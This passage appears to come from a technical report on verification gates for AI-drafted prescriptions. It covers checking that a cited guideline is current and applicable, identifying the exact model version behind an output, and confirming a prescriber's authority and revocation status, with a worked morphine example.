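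A draft can also recommend the same action as a guideline but omit the guideline's caution. Many guideline panels use GRADE, a method that rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence. A panel may write "consider" because the evidence is poor or because patients' preferences differ. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* warns that models may turn such a recommendation into definite advice. A check could require the draft to show the panel's rating next to the dose.

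### Checking that the source applies to the patient

A guideline may apply only to certain ages, levels of kidney function or countries. Software can store these conditions for each recommendation and compare them with the patient's record, but the check can be wrong if the record is out of date. For example, if a morphine recommendation covers only adults with normal kidney function, a patient whose kidney function has fallen since yesterday could still appear to qualify if today's blood test isn't in the record.

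Models are also more likely to keep old content when a revision changes who should receive a treatment. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, outdated content remained in 10.6% of answers when the guideline had widened the group of patients, 9.2% when it had narrowed it, and 3.0% when it had only added a recommendation. A check should therefore take the conditions for receiving a treatment from the guideline itself instead of the model's summary.

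A draft that doesn't match a guideline should usually go to a clinician instead of being blocked. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from a guideline, such as a patient's preferences or other illnesses.

Even a patient who meets every condition in a guideline may differ from the people in the trials behind it. Alu and Oluwadare cite US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures showing that Black Americans made up 8% of participants in trials of drugs approved in 2020, but about 13% of the population. They propose a warning for recommendations based on unrepresentative studies. Clinicians would learn from the warning that the evidence is weaker for their patient, but not which dose would be better.

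### Checking that the source is still current

The best-known estimates of how quickly medical evidence ages are old. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, followed 100 reviews and looked for new evidence important enough to require an update. Half needed an update within 5.5 years, 23% within two years, and 7% already needed one on the day of publication. Shekelle and colleagues (2001) assessed 17 US government guidelines and estimated that half were outdated after 5.8 years. Researchers publish much more now, so evidence may age faster.

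The formula for outdated records also works fairly well here. If half of all sources go out of date within 5.5 years, λ is (ln 2)/5.5, or about 0.126 per year. The formula gives a 22% chance that a source is outdated after two years, close to the 23% that Shojania and colleagues found. It doesn't cover reviews that were already outdated when published. A daily check would be more than enough for a single guideline. But in a library of 1,000 sources, about one would go out of date every three days, so someone has to maintain it all year.

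Official guideline updates can lag well behind the evidence. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a 2021 lymphoma guideline that specialists in German-speaking countries began revising in February 2024 and replaced in October 2025. During those 20 months, software comparing version numbers would have accepted the 2021 text as current. Clinical reference services such as UpToDate and *BMJ Best Practice* update continuously, which shortens the delay.

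An outdated recommendation can harm a patient. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug that a 2024 European urology guideline advised doctors to consider. A model that still follows this advice could steer a patient towards a drug without a confirmed survival benefit, and delay a better treatment or entry into a clinical trial.

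Drug labels need a separate check because a manufacturer or regulator can change a dose or add a warning between guideline revisions. The US government's DailyMed database gives each label a permanent identifier and a version number, so software can compare a hospital's copy with the current label. The comparison works only if the AI system records which version it used. The FDA recommends that sources carry a date or version.

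Retractions are easier to check, because journals publish notices that PubMed and Crossref pass on. AI tools still often miss them. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine AI tools on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical, between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed for research, did not do so for any.

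In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three models about the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about half of the 93 cases. The questions pointed towards those papers, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 answers.

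Nobody can simply delete a retracted paper from a trained model, so Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking the references after the model has written its answer. This check will catch a draft that cites the retracted paper directly, but will miss one that cites a guideline that relied on the paper. To catch that, software would have to check the guideline's own references, and a person would have to decide whether the recommendation still holds without the retracted study.

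### A design that builds in these checks

Alu and Oluwadare's source-verified framework, still a conceptual design, combines several of these checks. Each item in its library would list its authors, publication date, version and GRADE rating. The system would run more than one kind of search and use only passages above a relevance threshold. A second AI, the "critic", would then compare the draft with the cited passages before the clinician saw it.

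The system would also log every change to the library. If someone later questioned a morphine dose, an auditor could see which version of the guideline the library held on the day the dose was recommended. The hospital could then search the log for other patients whose recommendations relied on the same version.

Alu and Oluwadare acknowledge that an answer that links to a source can still be wrong if the source is outdated or biased. They also call maintaining the library a monumental task, because someone has to license the content, keep it up to date and resolve conflicts between guidelines. The critic doesn't reduce this work, because it compares the draft only with what the library contains.

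### A worked example with a revised dosing table

Suppose the morphine patient is 74, and version 1 of a pain guideline recommends 10 mg of oral morphine every four hours for all adults after surgery. The hospital added this version to its library in January. In June, the publisher released version 2, which halves the dose for people over 70 and recommends a different drug for anyone with a kidney injury. Nobody updated the library, so in October the AI drafts a prescription for 10 mg and correctly quotes version 1. (The guideline and doses are invented.)

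| Check | Does it catch the outdated dose? |
|---|---|
| Look up the guideline in a public database | No, the guideline exists |
| Search for the quote in the hospital's copy | No, the quote is accurate |
| Have a second AI compare the dose with the quote | No, they match |
| Compare the patient with the guideline's conditions | No, version 1 covers all adults |
| Look for a retraction notice | No, the publisher revised the guideline without retracting it |
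| Reject sources more than five years old | No, version 1 is only two years old |
| Apply the hospital's maximum dose | Only if someone has lowered the maximum for older patients |
| Compare the version with the publisher's current one | Yes |

Most of these checks compare the draft with the hospital's copy, so they can't detect that the copy is outdated. A pharmacist who has read version 2 might also notice the error. The version check can fail too, for instance if the publisher corrects the table without changing the version number. Software could catch this by storing a digital fingerprint of the table and comparing it with the publisher's page, if the publisher lets software read it.

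After a failed version check, the hospital would add version 2 to its library, remove version 1 or mark it as expired so that the search doesn't retrieve both, and ask for a new draft. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that the new draft could still include only part of the change. It might halve the dose for the patient's age but miss the rule about kidney injury, so the gate should repeat all the checks against version 2.

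### Do citations create false confidence?

Citations can make people trust an answer more than it deserves. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people rated answers as more credible when they had more citations, whether or not the citations supported them. It also cites an audit of AI search engines in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of the cited statements. Physicians who tried OpenEvidence felt more confident when they saw citations to guidelines, which Alu and Oluwadare count as a strength. But the physicians' confidence could have risen just as much if the citations had been wrong.

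The main reply is that a reviewer can use a precise citation to refute a claim. In the worked example, the version check catches the error only because the draft names version 1. If the model had written "10 mg" from memory, the software would have had no version to compare. A failed citation check removes the stated reason for trusting the dose, but it doesn't prove the dose wrong, since GPT-5 gave bad references for correct exam answers too.

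This reply is convincing only if someone checks the citation, and Zhang and colleagues note that clinicians under time pressure may not be able to do so efficiently. Software can do much of the checking before the clinician sees the draft, by looking up the reference, matching the quote, and searching for newer versions and retractions. It could then show the clinician the exact passage and the conditions under which it applies. The worry about false confidence seems justified for citations that nobody has checked.

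## Identifying the model and configuration that produced the output

When a hospital tests an AI system, it learns how one combination of model, instructions and data connections behaves. Suppose the hospital in the morphine case tested its drafting system in September, and the vendor changed the model the night before the patient's discharge. The September results might not hold for the new model, but the doctor would see the same product name on the screen as before.

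### What to record

A product name is not enough to identify the system. Two hospitals can buy the same product and get different drafts because one of them edited the instructions or connected another drug database. To know what produced the morphine draft, the hospital would need a record of at least the product, its instructions and any connected drug databases.

| Component | What to record | How a change could affect the morphine draft |
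|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version and, for a model on the hospital's own computers, a digest of the weights | The new model calculates doses differently |
| Instructions | The full text | Someone has deleted the line about checking kidney function |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits | A shorter limit cuts off the latest results |
| Document index | Version of the library and date of indexing | The search finds an old pain guideline |
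| Tools | Name and version of each | An updated dose calculator uses another formula |
| Alert thresholds | The value at which each warning appears | The kidney warning appears only at a worse result |
| Interface to the record | Software version and the list of codes it reads | Kidney results filed under a new code never reach the model |

A cryptographic digest is a short string computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same digest. Hospitals can compute digests of the instructions, the tool list and the document index too. A digest shows that a file has changed but not what changed, so the hospital should also keep the files.

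*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt et al., 2026) tested six models as agents that write radiology documentation in a simulation, and its methods table is a good example of such a record. For the two agents that ran on local computers, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the table lists the name and version of the program that ran the model, the maximum input length, and the first 12 characters of the SHA-256 digest. Twelve characters are enough to tell two ordinary versions apart, but a gate that has to resist deliberate tampering should compare all 64.

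They also recorded that both local models were compressed to about 4 bits per weight, which saves memory but may slightly reduce accuracy. If a hospital validates the full model and then runs the compressed one, both versions are named Gemma-4-31B but their digests differ.

Two other models ran through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting AI models. Different hosts can run the same model differently, so the researchers sent each model's requests only to its developer and allowed no fallback to another company.

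The researchers had less control over GPT-6.1-Sol, which they reached through OpenAI's service. OpenAI offered no dated snapshot of it, so the researchers noted that the company might update the model without changing its name. Claude Sonnet 5.5's identifier has no date either, but they gave this warning only for GPT-6.1-Sol. Hospitals can't tell from the form of an identifier whether it always refers to the same version of a model, and should ask the provider.

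### How a model changes behind an unchanged name

Many providers offer both an alias, which they can point at newer versions, and snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. For example, "gpt-4o" is an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, includes reliance on an alias, because the weights, prompts and safety filters can change without notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counted three dated versions of GPT-4o and warned that the default could change with each release.

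*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider serves the same model differently, perhaps by compressing it or adding a filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the product name. Neither change is visible in the response. Providers compete on capability and cost, so they have ongoing reasons to make both kinds of change.

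The best-known measurement is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. They found large differences in mathematics, code and the handling of sensitive questions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. According to *Auditing a Moving Target*, OpenAI never disclosed when and how it had updated the models.

Even a dated snapshot may change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how strongly an AI evaluator influences the agents it scores. The researchers ran it eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with the same protocol and GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024. The average strength of the effect was 1.18 in May and exactly zero in every June run. They call a silent update to the snapshot the only plausible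 explanation. That seems too strong, because a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce an exact zero in all eight runs.

*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. After an unannounced change, a hospital could hold a valid test report for a model that no longer writes its drafts.

Providers also retire old models, so a hospital can't stay on a validated version forever. An investigator can't rerun a retired model that wrote a disputed prescription. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download their weights, so the hospital can keep a copy and run the same version for as long as it has suitable computers.

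### Alerts that broke after a change

Decision support systems failed in this way long before language models. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, because the alert still checked for the old code.

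Another alert, for lead screening in children, stopped after someone edited its rule by mistake. An EHR software upgrade set off many spurious alerts. In the fourth case, a fault in an outside drug-classification system led an alert to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one. The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year.

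Only the lead-screening failure came from a change to the alert's own rule. Checking the rule's version would not have caught the other three failures, so the hospital also has to record the interface and the connected systems. The amiodarone failure was also hard to notice, because doctors rarely notice when a reminder doesn't appear. An AI system that stops receiving kidney results could be just as hard to catch, since its drafts might look as fluent as before.

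### Comparing the running system with the validated one

The check starts with a list of the components the hospital tested, including their versions and digests. Each time the system writes a draft, it attaches a list with the same details for the components it used. The gate compares the two lists and allows the draft, restricts its use or blocks it.

The identifier has to come with each response. If the gate looks up the model's version at midnight and the vendor switches models at one o'clock, the morning's drafts pass a check on a model that didn't write them. Eminovic and colleagues recorded the identifier that the commercial services reported on every call. For a hosted model, the hospital still has to trust the provider to report the identifier correctly. The provider could support its report with an attestation, which here would be a signed statement from an authoritative source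 that a particular version wrote the response.

In the morphine case, the gate would find a new model version that the hospital hasn't tested. A sensible hospital would block the system from drafting opioid prescriptions but might let it keep drafting appointment letters that someone reads before sending. If the version is missing, the gate should fail closed, meaning it refuses the action when it can't complete the check. The doctor can still write the prescription without the AI.

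*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents. When a provider releases a new model version, the institution immediately suspends the affected agent and discards its old baseline of normal behaviour. The agent returns only after passing a new validation, which nobody can waive for agents in the first two risk tiers. Staff may therefore lose a tool without warning. This is tolerable for drafting, but suspending an alert that catches sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could harm patients. Keeping the old version running during the tests would avoid the interruption, if the vendor allows it.

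If the provider changes the model but reports the same identifier, the hospital can catch the change only by testing the system's behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes grouping test cases by type of risk and holding a formal review whenever the results cross an agreed threshold. Grouping matters because an update can improve the average and still make some cases worse. Suppose the old model gets 60 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the new one corrects 35 of these but gets 15 others wrong that the old one got right. Total errors fall to 40, but if the 15 new errors are all opioid doses for patients with kidney injuries, the hospital should not accept the update for those patients.

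*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, gives a simple measure of change between two versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining, referring the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions choose differently. If 6 of 300 test cases move from "draft the order" to "refer to a person", the estimate of D is 2%. The change may be an improvement, so someone has to read the six cases. D also misses changes within one type of outcome. If the new model drafts an order for 20 mg of morphine where the old one drafted 10 mg, the difference doesn't count towards D. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the correctness of the answers too.

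A small test set can also miss rare changes. If none of 300 randomly chosen cases changes, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true rate is still about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). At a hospital with 20,000 drafts a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 changed drafts. Hospitals should probably include far more high-risk cases in the test set than random selection would.

### When the version matches but the output is wrong

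An exact match shows that the hospital is running the system it tested, but it doesn't guarantee the same output twice. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and even with the randomness turned down, small rounding differences on a busy server can change a word and everything after it. In the radiology study, a language model checked the agents' proposed actions. In three runs on the same 20 correct sequences of actions, it allowed 16 or 17 each time.

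A test can miss an error that occurs in only some runs. If the system drafts a dangerous dose for a certain patient in one in 50 runs, a single test run has a 98% chance of missing it. Twenty runs would still have a 67% chance of missing it, and the hospital would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The patients can also change while the software stays the same. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic, a large EHR company. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the alert had begun raising spurious alarms because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients. A version check would not have caught this. To notice it, a hospital has to track how often the system raises an alert and how often those alerts are correct, and compare both figures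 with those from the original test.

### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, the FDA reviews some clinical AI as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI developers, who may want to retrain their models several times a year. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies future changes when it first submits the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

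Under the guidance, the manufacturer's plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. For a hypothetical tool that recommends morphine doses, a plan might allow retraining on newer patient data if the error rate doesn't rise in any age group. Adding a different opioid would need a new submission unless the plan covered it.

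The manufacturer may have tested an authorised update on patients unlike the hospital's own, so the gate should treat the update as a new version until the hospital has run its own cases through it. These plans also cover only devices that the FDA reviews. A company that builds a device on another company's hosted model can't describe in advance a change that its supplier makes without notice.

### The US disclosure rule and its removal

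For about two years, US rules also required disclosure about AI tools that the FDA had never reviewed. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, an overview of its January 2024 rule, certified software supports the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

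From January 2025, HTI-1 required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

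ONC proposed dropping both requirements in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It reported that developers believed most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. ONC had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now found no sign of such benefits. Developers had also objected that the rule applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar AI. Finally, ONC wanted to promote innovation and comply with a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

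The lack of public evidence is a weak argument, because the attributes had been available for less than a year and a hospital committee that consulted them before buying a tool would have had little reason to say so publicly. The complaint about uneven treatment is stronger, although extending the rule to other companies would also have addressed it. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat similar technologies alike.

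ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule removes both the source attributes and the risk-management requirement. Most of it takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers, was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

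Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the attributes' main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not bedside clinicians. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but held that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic argues, however, that many decision-support tools inside the EHR fall outside the FDA's device review.

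The attributes would not have identified the model behind the morphine draft, because they described a tool in general and none identified the version that produced a particular output. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HTI-5 also ends the requirement for developers to review and update their risk-management practices and source attributes, which is probably the bigger loss for this check.

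Hospitals that want this information currently have to require it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 attributes at purchase and again with every model update, and to monitor the tools themselves. To run the version check, a hospital would also need the vendor to report the exact version with every output, give notice before changing any component, and keep the old version available while the hospital tests the new one. If the vendor rents its model from another company, it needs similar promises from that company, or it may not learn of a change before the hospital does.

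A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The clinic's only way to notice that the model changed overnight may then be to rerun a fixed set of test cases every morning.

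## Checking who may sign and whether that authority has been revoked

The doctor named on the morphine draft stopped working at the hospital yesterday. If nobody has closed the account, the doctor can still log in at 10:15 and sign. The login shows only that someone has the right password. That person's authority to prescribe morphine to this patient today depends on five separate facts, and no single organisation knows them all.

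| Question | Who would know | Answer for the departed doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the person named on the account? | Whoever checked their identity and issued the login | Yes |
| Is their medical licence valid? | The state medical board | Yes |
| Does the hospital allow them to practise there? | The hospital's credentialing office | No, since yesterday |
| May they order this drug or procedure? | For morphine, the federal drug agency; for an operation, the hospital | Yes |
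| May they treat this patient? | The ward, from its list of who is caring for whom | No, a colleague has taken over |

One valid credential doesn't guarantee that a clinician's others are valid. US doctors who prescribe controlled drugs such as morphine need both a state licence and a three-year registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DOJ Office of the Inspector General checked 300 practitioners with active registrations for its *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) and found that three had an expired state licence. The sample wasn't random, so the 1% rate can't be applied to all 1.9 million registered practitioners. The auditors also found that DEA's system had approved about 1.5 million renewals in three years without a second review by staff. DEA objected to the term "auto-approved" but accepted all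 five of the audit's recommendations.

Some professions can't prescribe at all. In an older investigation, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that Medicare had paid for drugs ordered by chiropractors and others without prescribing authority, including tens of thousands of controlled drugs.

The law can also answer the last question. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), a US practitioner normally has to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs remotely. One examination is enough for all later remote prescriptions to that patient, even for a different illness. DEA has waived this requirement until December 31, 2026, and has sent a permanent rule to the White House for review, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *DEA sends final telehealth prescribing rule to White House for review*. If the requirement returns, a gate for remote prescriptions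 of these drugs would have to check the patient's record for an in-person visit to the signer.

### Signing for a controlled drug in the United States

The United States has had detailed rules for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs since 2010. They are part of 21 CFR Part 1311, and the current text is in the eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*.

The process starts with identity proofing. A doctor in a small practice proves their identity to an approved outside company, which must issue the login credential through two channels, such as email and post, so a thief who can read the doctor's email shouldn't be able to collect it. A hospital can do the proofing itself. Its credentialing office compares the person with a government photo ID and confirms that their state licence and DEA registration are in good standing. Some hospital doctors have no DEA registration of their own and prescribe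 under the hospital's number, with a code that identifies them. After these checks, a separate department or an outside company issues the credential.

The hospital also has to give the doctor permission to sign. Two people approve a list of permitted prescribers and send it to a separate department. One person there enters the permissions and another activates them, so a single careless or dishonest employee can't add a prescriber.

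When the doctor is ready to sign, the software shows the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity, the directions and the prescriber's details. The doctor marks the prescription as ready and then authenticates with two of three factors: something they know (such as a password), something they have (a separate device) or a biometric (such as a fingerprint). Completing this step legally signs the prescription. If someone changes the dose after the prescription is marked as ready but before it is signed, the doctor has to review it again. Changing the dose after signing cancels the prescription.

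A doctor can sign several prescriptions with one authentication, but only for a single patient and only after marking each one as ready. This makes it harder to approve a long queue of AI drafts at once, though the software still can't detect whether the doctor read them.

A pharmacy may do little to check who signed a prescription. Doctors may sign with their own digital certificate, a file that links a person to a cryptographic key. In a simpler method, the prescribing software signs with its own key and sends the pharmacy a field marking the prescription as signed by the doctor. The pharmacy's software then only has to check that field or show it to the pharmacist, so preventing unauthorized signing depends mainly on the hospital's list of permitted prescribers.

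The hospital must revoke permission to sign on the day it discovers that the doctor has left, that the DEA registration has expired without renewal, or that DEA has suspended or revoked it. Doctors must report a lost or stolen device within one business day of noticing, and the hospital must then cut off access immediately. In the morphine case, the hospital would have to revoke the doctor's permission on the day it learned of the departure, but the rules set no deadline for learning of it. Losing a state licence is also not among the listed reasons for revocation, although a hospital that heard about it would presumably withdraw permission anyway.

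As a backstop, the software sends each doctor a monthly log of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name. Doctors have one business day to report any prescription they didn't sign. The log may arrive up to seven days after the month ends, so a doctor might first see a forged prescription from October 1 on November 7.

### Shared, stolen and forged credentials

These rules depend on doctors keeping their credentials to themselves. DEA's *North Carolina Physician Sentenced to Prison* (2026) describes a doctor who let office staff at an online clinic use his DEA number. Between 2018 and 2022, they issued more than 25,000 prescriptions in his name for buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction. He generally had no contact with the patients beforehand. The clinic paid him $452,830, and in August 2026 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

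The DEA number was genuine, so checking it would not have stopped these prescriptions. Two-factor signing makes it harder to share signing credentials, but a doctor can still hand over both the password and the device. Checking for any record that the doctor had seen the patient might have worked better.

In another case, criminals obtained new credentials in real doctors' names. *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, describes a group that collected the personal details of dozens of doctors, bought fake driving licences, and paid corrupt phone company employees to transfer the doctors' phone numbers to the group. The members used these to open prescribing accounts and issued at least 5,600 fraudulent prescriptions for drugs including oxycodone, a strong opioid.

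In this case, identity proofing failed. Once someone has accepted an impostor as the doctor, two-factor signing only confirms that the same impostor is signing each time. The real doctors might also have seen nothing odd in their monthly logs, because each prescribing application produces a separate log.

A hospital's credentialing office can face the same kind of fraud. In 2023, a former doctor applied for a medical post in Oklahoma using another doctor's name, forged diplomas and a forged Missouri licence, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Former Doctor Sentenced for Stealing Identity to Apply for Medical Jobs* (2026). Looking up the name with the Missouri board might only have confirmed that a doctor of that name had a licence. The hospital would also have had to check that the applicant was that doctor, for instance by contacting the licensed doctor through details the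 board already held.

### Germany's professional card

German doctors sign electronic prescriptions with a chip card. Under the German Medical Association's policy for the card, *Zertifikatsrichtlinie Heilberufsausweis* (Bundesärztekammer, 2018), a company can make the card and its certificates only after the doctor's professional chamber has confirmed the applicant's profession and approved production. If the chamber later asks the company to revoke the card, the company must do so without delay and update the card's online status at once. The company can't undo or backdate a revocation, and revoking one certificate revokes all the others on the card.

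Doctors can revoke their own cards too. Eviden Trustcenter's *PKI Disclosure Statements HBA* (2024) gives them a web link and a telephone hotline for this, and lists suspected misuse among the company's own grounds for revoking a card.

According to *FAQ E-Rezept*, a guide from the regional doctors' association KVWL, prescriptions then go through a central service that checks the doctor's signature. The service's specification, gematik's *E-Rezept Fachdienst* (2023), allows only callers with certain roles, such as doctor, dentist or hospital, to create prescriptions. Because a hospital can hold one of these roles, the role check can't identify the individual prescriber, so the signature has to.

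The German arrangement has a clear advantage when a doctor loses the right to practise. The chamber can have one card revoked, whereas in the United States every hospital and practice has to update its own list. The German arrangement would not help much with the morphine draft, because the card certifies that its holder is a doctor, and leaving a job doesn't change that. A German hospital, like an American one, would have to close the departed doctor's account itself.

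A card can also stop working while the doctor still has authority to sign. Bayerisches Ärzteblatt's *Austausch von Heilberufsausweisen bis 30. Juni 2026* (2026) warned Bavarian doctors that some cards would become unusable on July 1 because of faulty chips and new security requirements, even if their printed expiry date had not passed. A gate should refuse a signature from such a card, but it shouldn't record that the doctor has lost their licence.

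### How software learns of a revocation

Revoking a permission or credential means withdrawing it before it expires. Software can check for revocation in several ways, but none detects every revocation in time.

With a revocation list, the issuer regularly publishes the serial numbers of all revoked certificates. The prescribing software downloads the list and looks for the signer's certificate. This works even if the connection to the issuer fails for a while. But a certificate revoked just after publication looks valid until the next list comes out. The US rules allow prescribing software to keep using a stored list until the issuer publishes a new one.

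In a live status query, the software checks one certificate with its issuer when it verifies a signature. TeleSec's *Schnittstellenbeschreibung OCSP-Responder* (2026) describes such a service, which reports whether a certificate has been revoked and from what time. If the service doesn't respond and the hospital accepts the signature anyway, an attacker could get past the check by blocking the connection. Rejecting the signature would stop every prescription that needs the check, so the hospital would need another way to prescribe during an outage. Some status services take their answers from a periodic list, so even a live query can return old information.

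A short-lived credential expires so quickly that nobody needs to revoke it. Oswal and Cadeddu built a system that gives AI agents credentials lasting only minutes (*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, 2026). The system withdraws an agent's authority by not issuing its next credential. However, the old credential still works until it expires, and an outage at the issuer locks everyone out within minutes. The issuer also has to check the holder's authority at every renewal, or it will keep renewing the credential of a doctor who has left.

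### How long a revoked signer can still pass

Suppose the hospital's software checks a revocation list when a doctor logs in, and then gives the doctor a session credential that lasts for a fixed time. The longest time that a doctor without authority could still sign is

T = R + L + C.

R is the reporting lag, the time between a doctor losing authority and someone recording the loss in the system that produces the list. L is the interval between lists, and C is the lifetime of the session credential. In the worst case, the three times add up because the report can arrive just after a list comes out, and the doctor can log in just before the next one.

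Suppose the reporting lag is 24 hours, a new list comes out every hour, sessions last 15 minutes, and the doctor left at 17:00 yesterday.

| Event | Latest possible time |
|---|---|
| The personnel office reports the departure | 17:00 today |
| The next list includes the doctor | 18:00 today |
| A session opened under the old list expires | 18:15 today |

The total is 25 hours and 15 minutes, so the doctor could sign the morphine prescription at 10:15 with eight hours to spare.

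A live query at the moment of signing removes the hour and the 15 minutes, but the 24-hour reporting lag remains. The total delay shrinks by only 5%, and the signature at 10:15 would still pass. If the software runs the query only at login, the 15 minutes remain as well. Reporting departures within an hour would help the hospital far more. Even with the old list and sessions, the doctor's access would then have ended by 19:15 yesterday.

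The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required organisations to tell DEA within six hours when an employee with delegated power to order controlled drugs from suppliers left the organisation or lost that power. DEA amended its ordering rules in October 2025, in *Controlled Substances Ordering System (CSOS) Modernization*.

Real reporting lags can be much longer than a day. The Mississippi Board of Pharmacy's *Prescriber Notifications* web page lists, for pharmacists, prescribers who have lost their authority. One doctor died on March 26, 2024. The board learned of the death on April 26 and posted the notice on May 9. A pharmacist who relied on the page would have treated the doctor's prescriptions as valid for 44 days after the death. The board posted several suspensions between five days and two weeks after learning of them. Pharmacists may have learned of some of these sooner by other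 means.

Even prompt notice may not stop a doctor from prescribing after losing the authority to do so. DEA's *Peter Dashkoff, M.D.; Decision and Order* (2025) concerns an Arizona doctor who signed an agreement to stop practising on June 26, 2024. The agreement took effect at 4:48 p.m., when the medical board's director signed it and emailed it back. The doctor issued two prescriptions for morphine and one for lorazepam, a sedative, at 5:53 p.m., and another for lorazepam at 6:23 p.m. He testified that he had been too busy to check his email.

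DEA suspended the doctor's federal registration on September 9, 75 days after he lost his state authority. Software that checked only the registration would have accepted him throughout that period. A live query to the state board might have caught the prescriptions, if the board had updated its register within the hour. DEA eventually revoked the registration, although the doctor had by then regained his state authority. A gate therefore has to check both state authority and federal registration, because either can change without the other.

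### Delegating to an AI agent

An AI agent has no medical licence or DEA registration, so it has to work under the authority of a clinician or a hospital. US rules for controlled drugs allow a doctor's "agent" to enter the prescription data, but the doctor must review and sign the prescription and is responsible if it breaks the law. The rules predate today's AI agents, but an AI system that fills in the morphine draft seems to be doing the same job as a human assistant. The AI system can't sign the prescription, because only the named practitioner may complete the two-factor step.

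Giving an agent the doctor's own login is the easiest way to connect it, but also the worst. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that nobody could then use a log to tell the agent's actions from the doctor's. The hospital also couldn't stop the agent without locking out the doctor.

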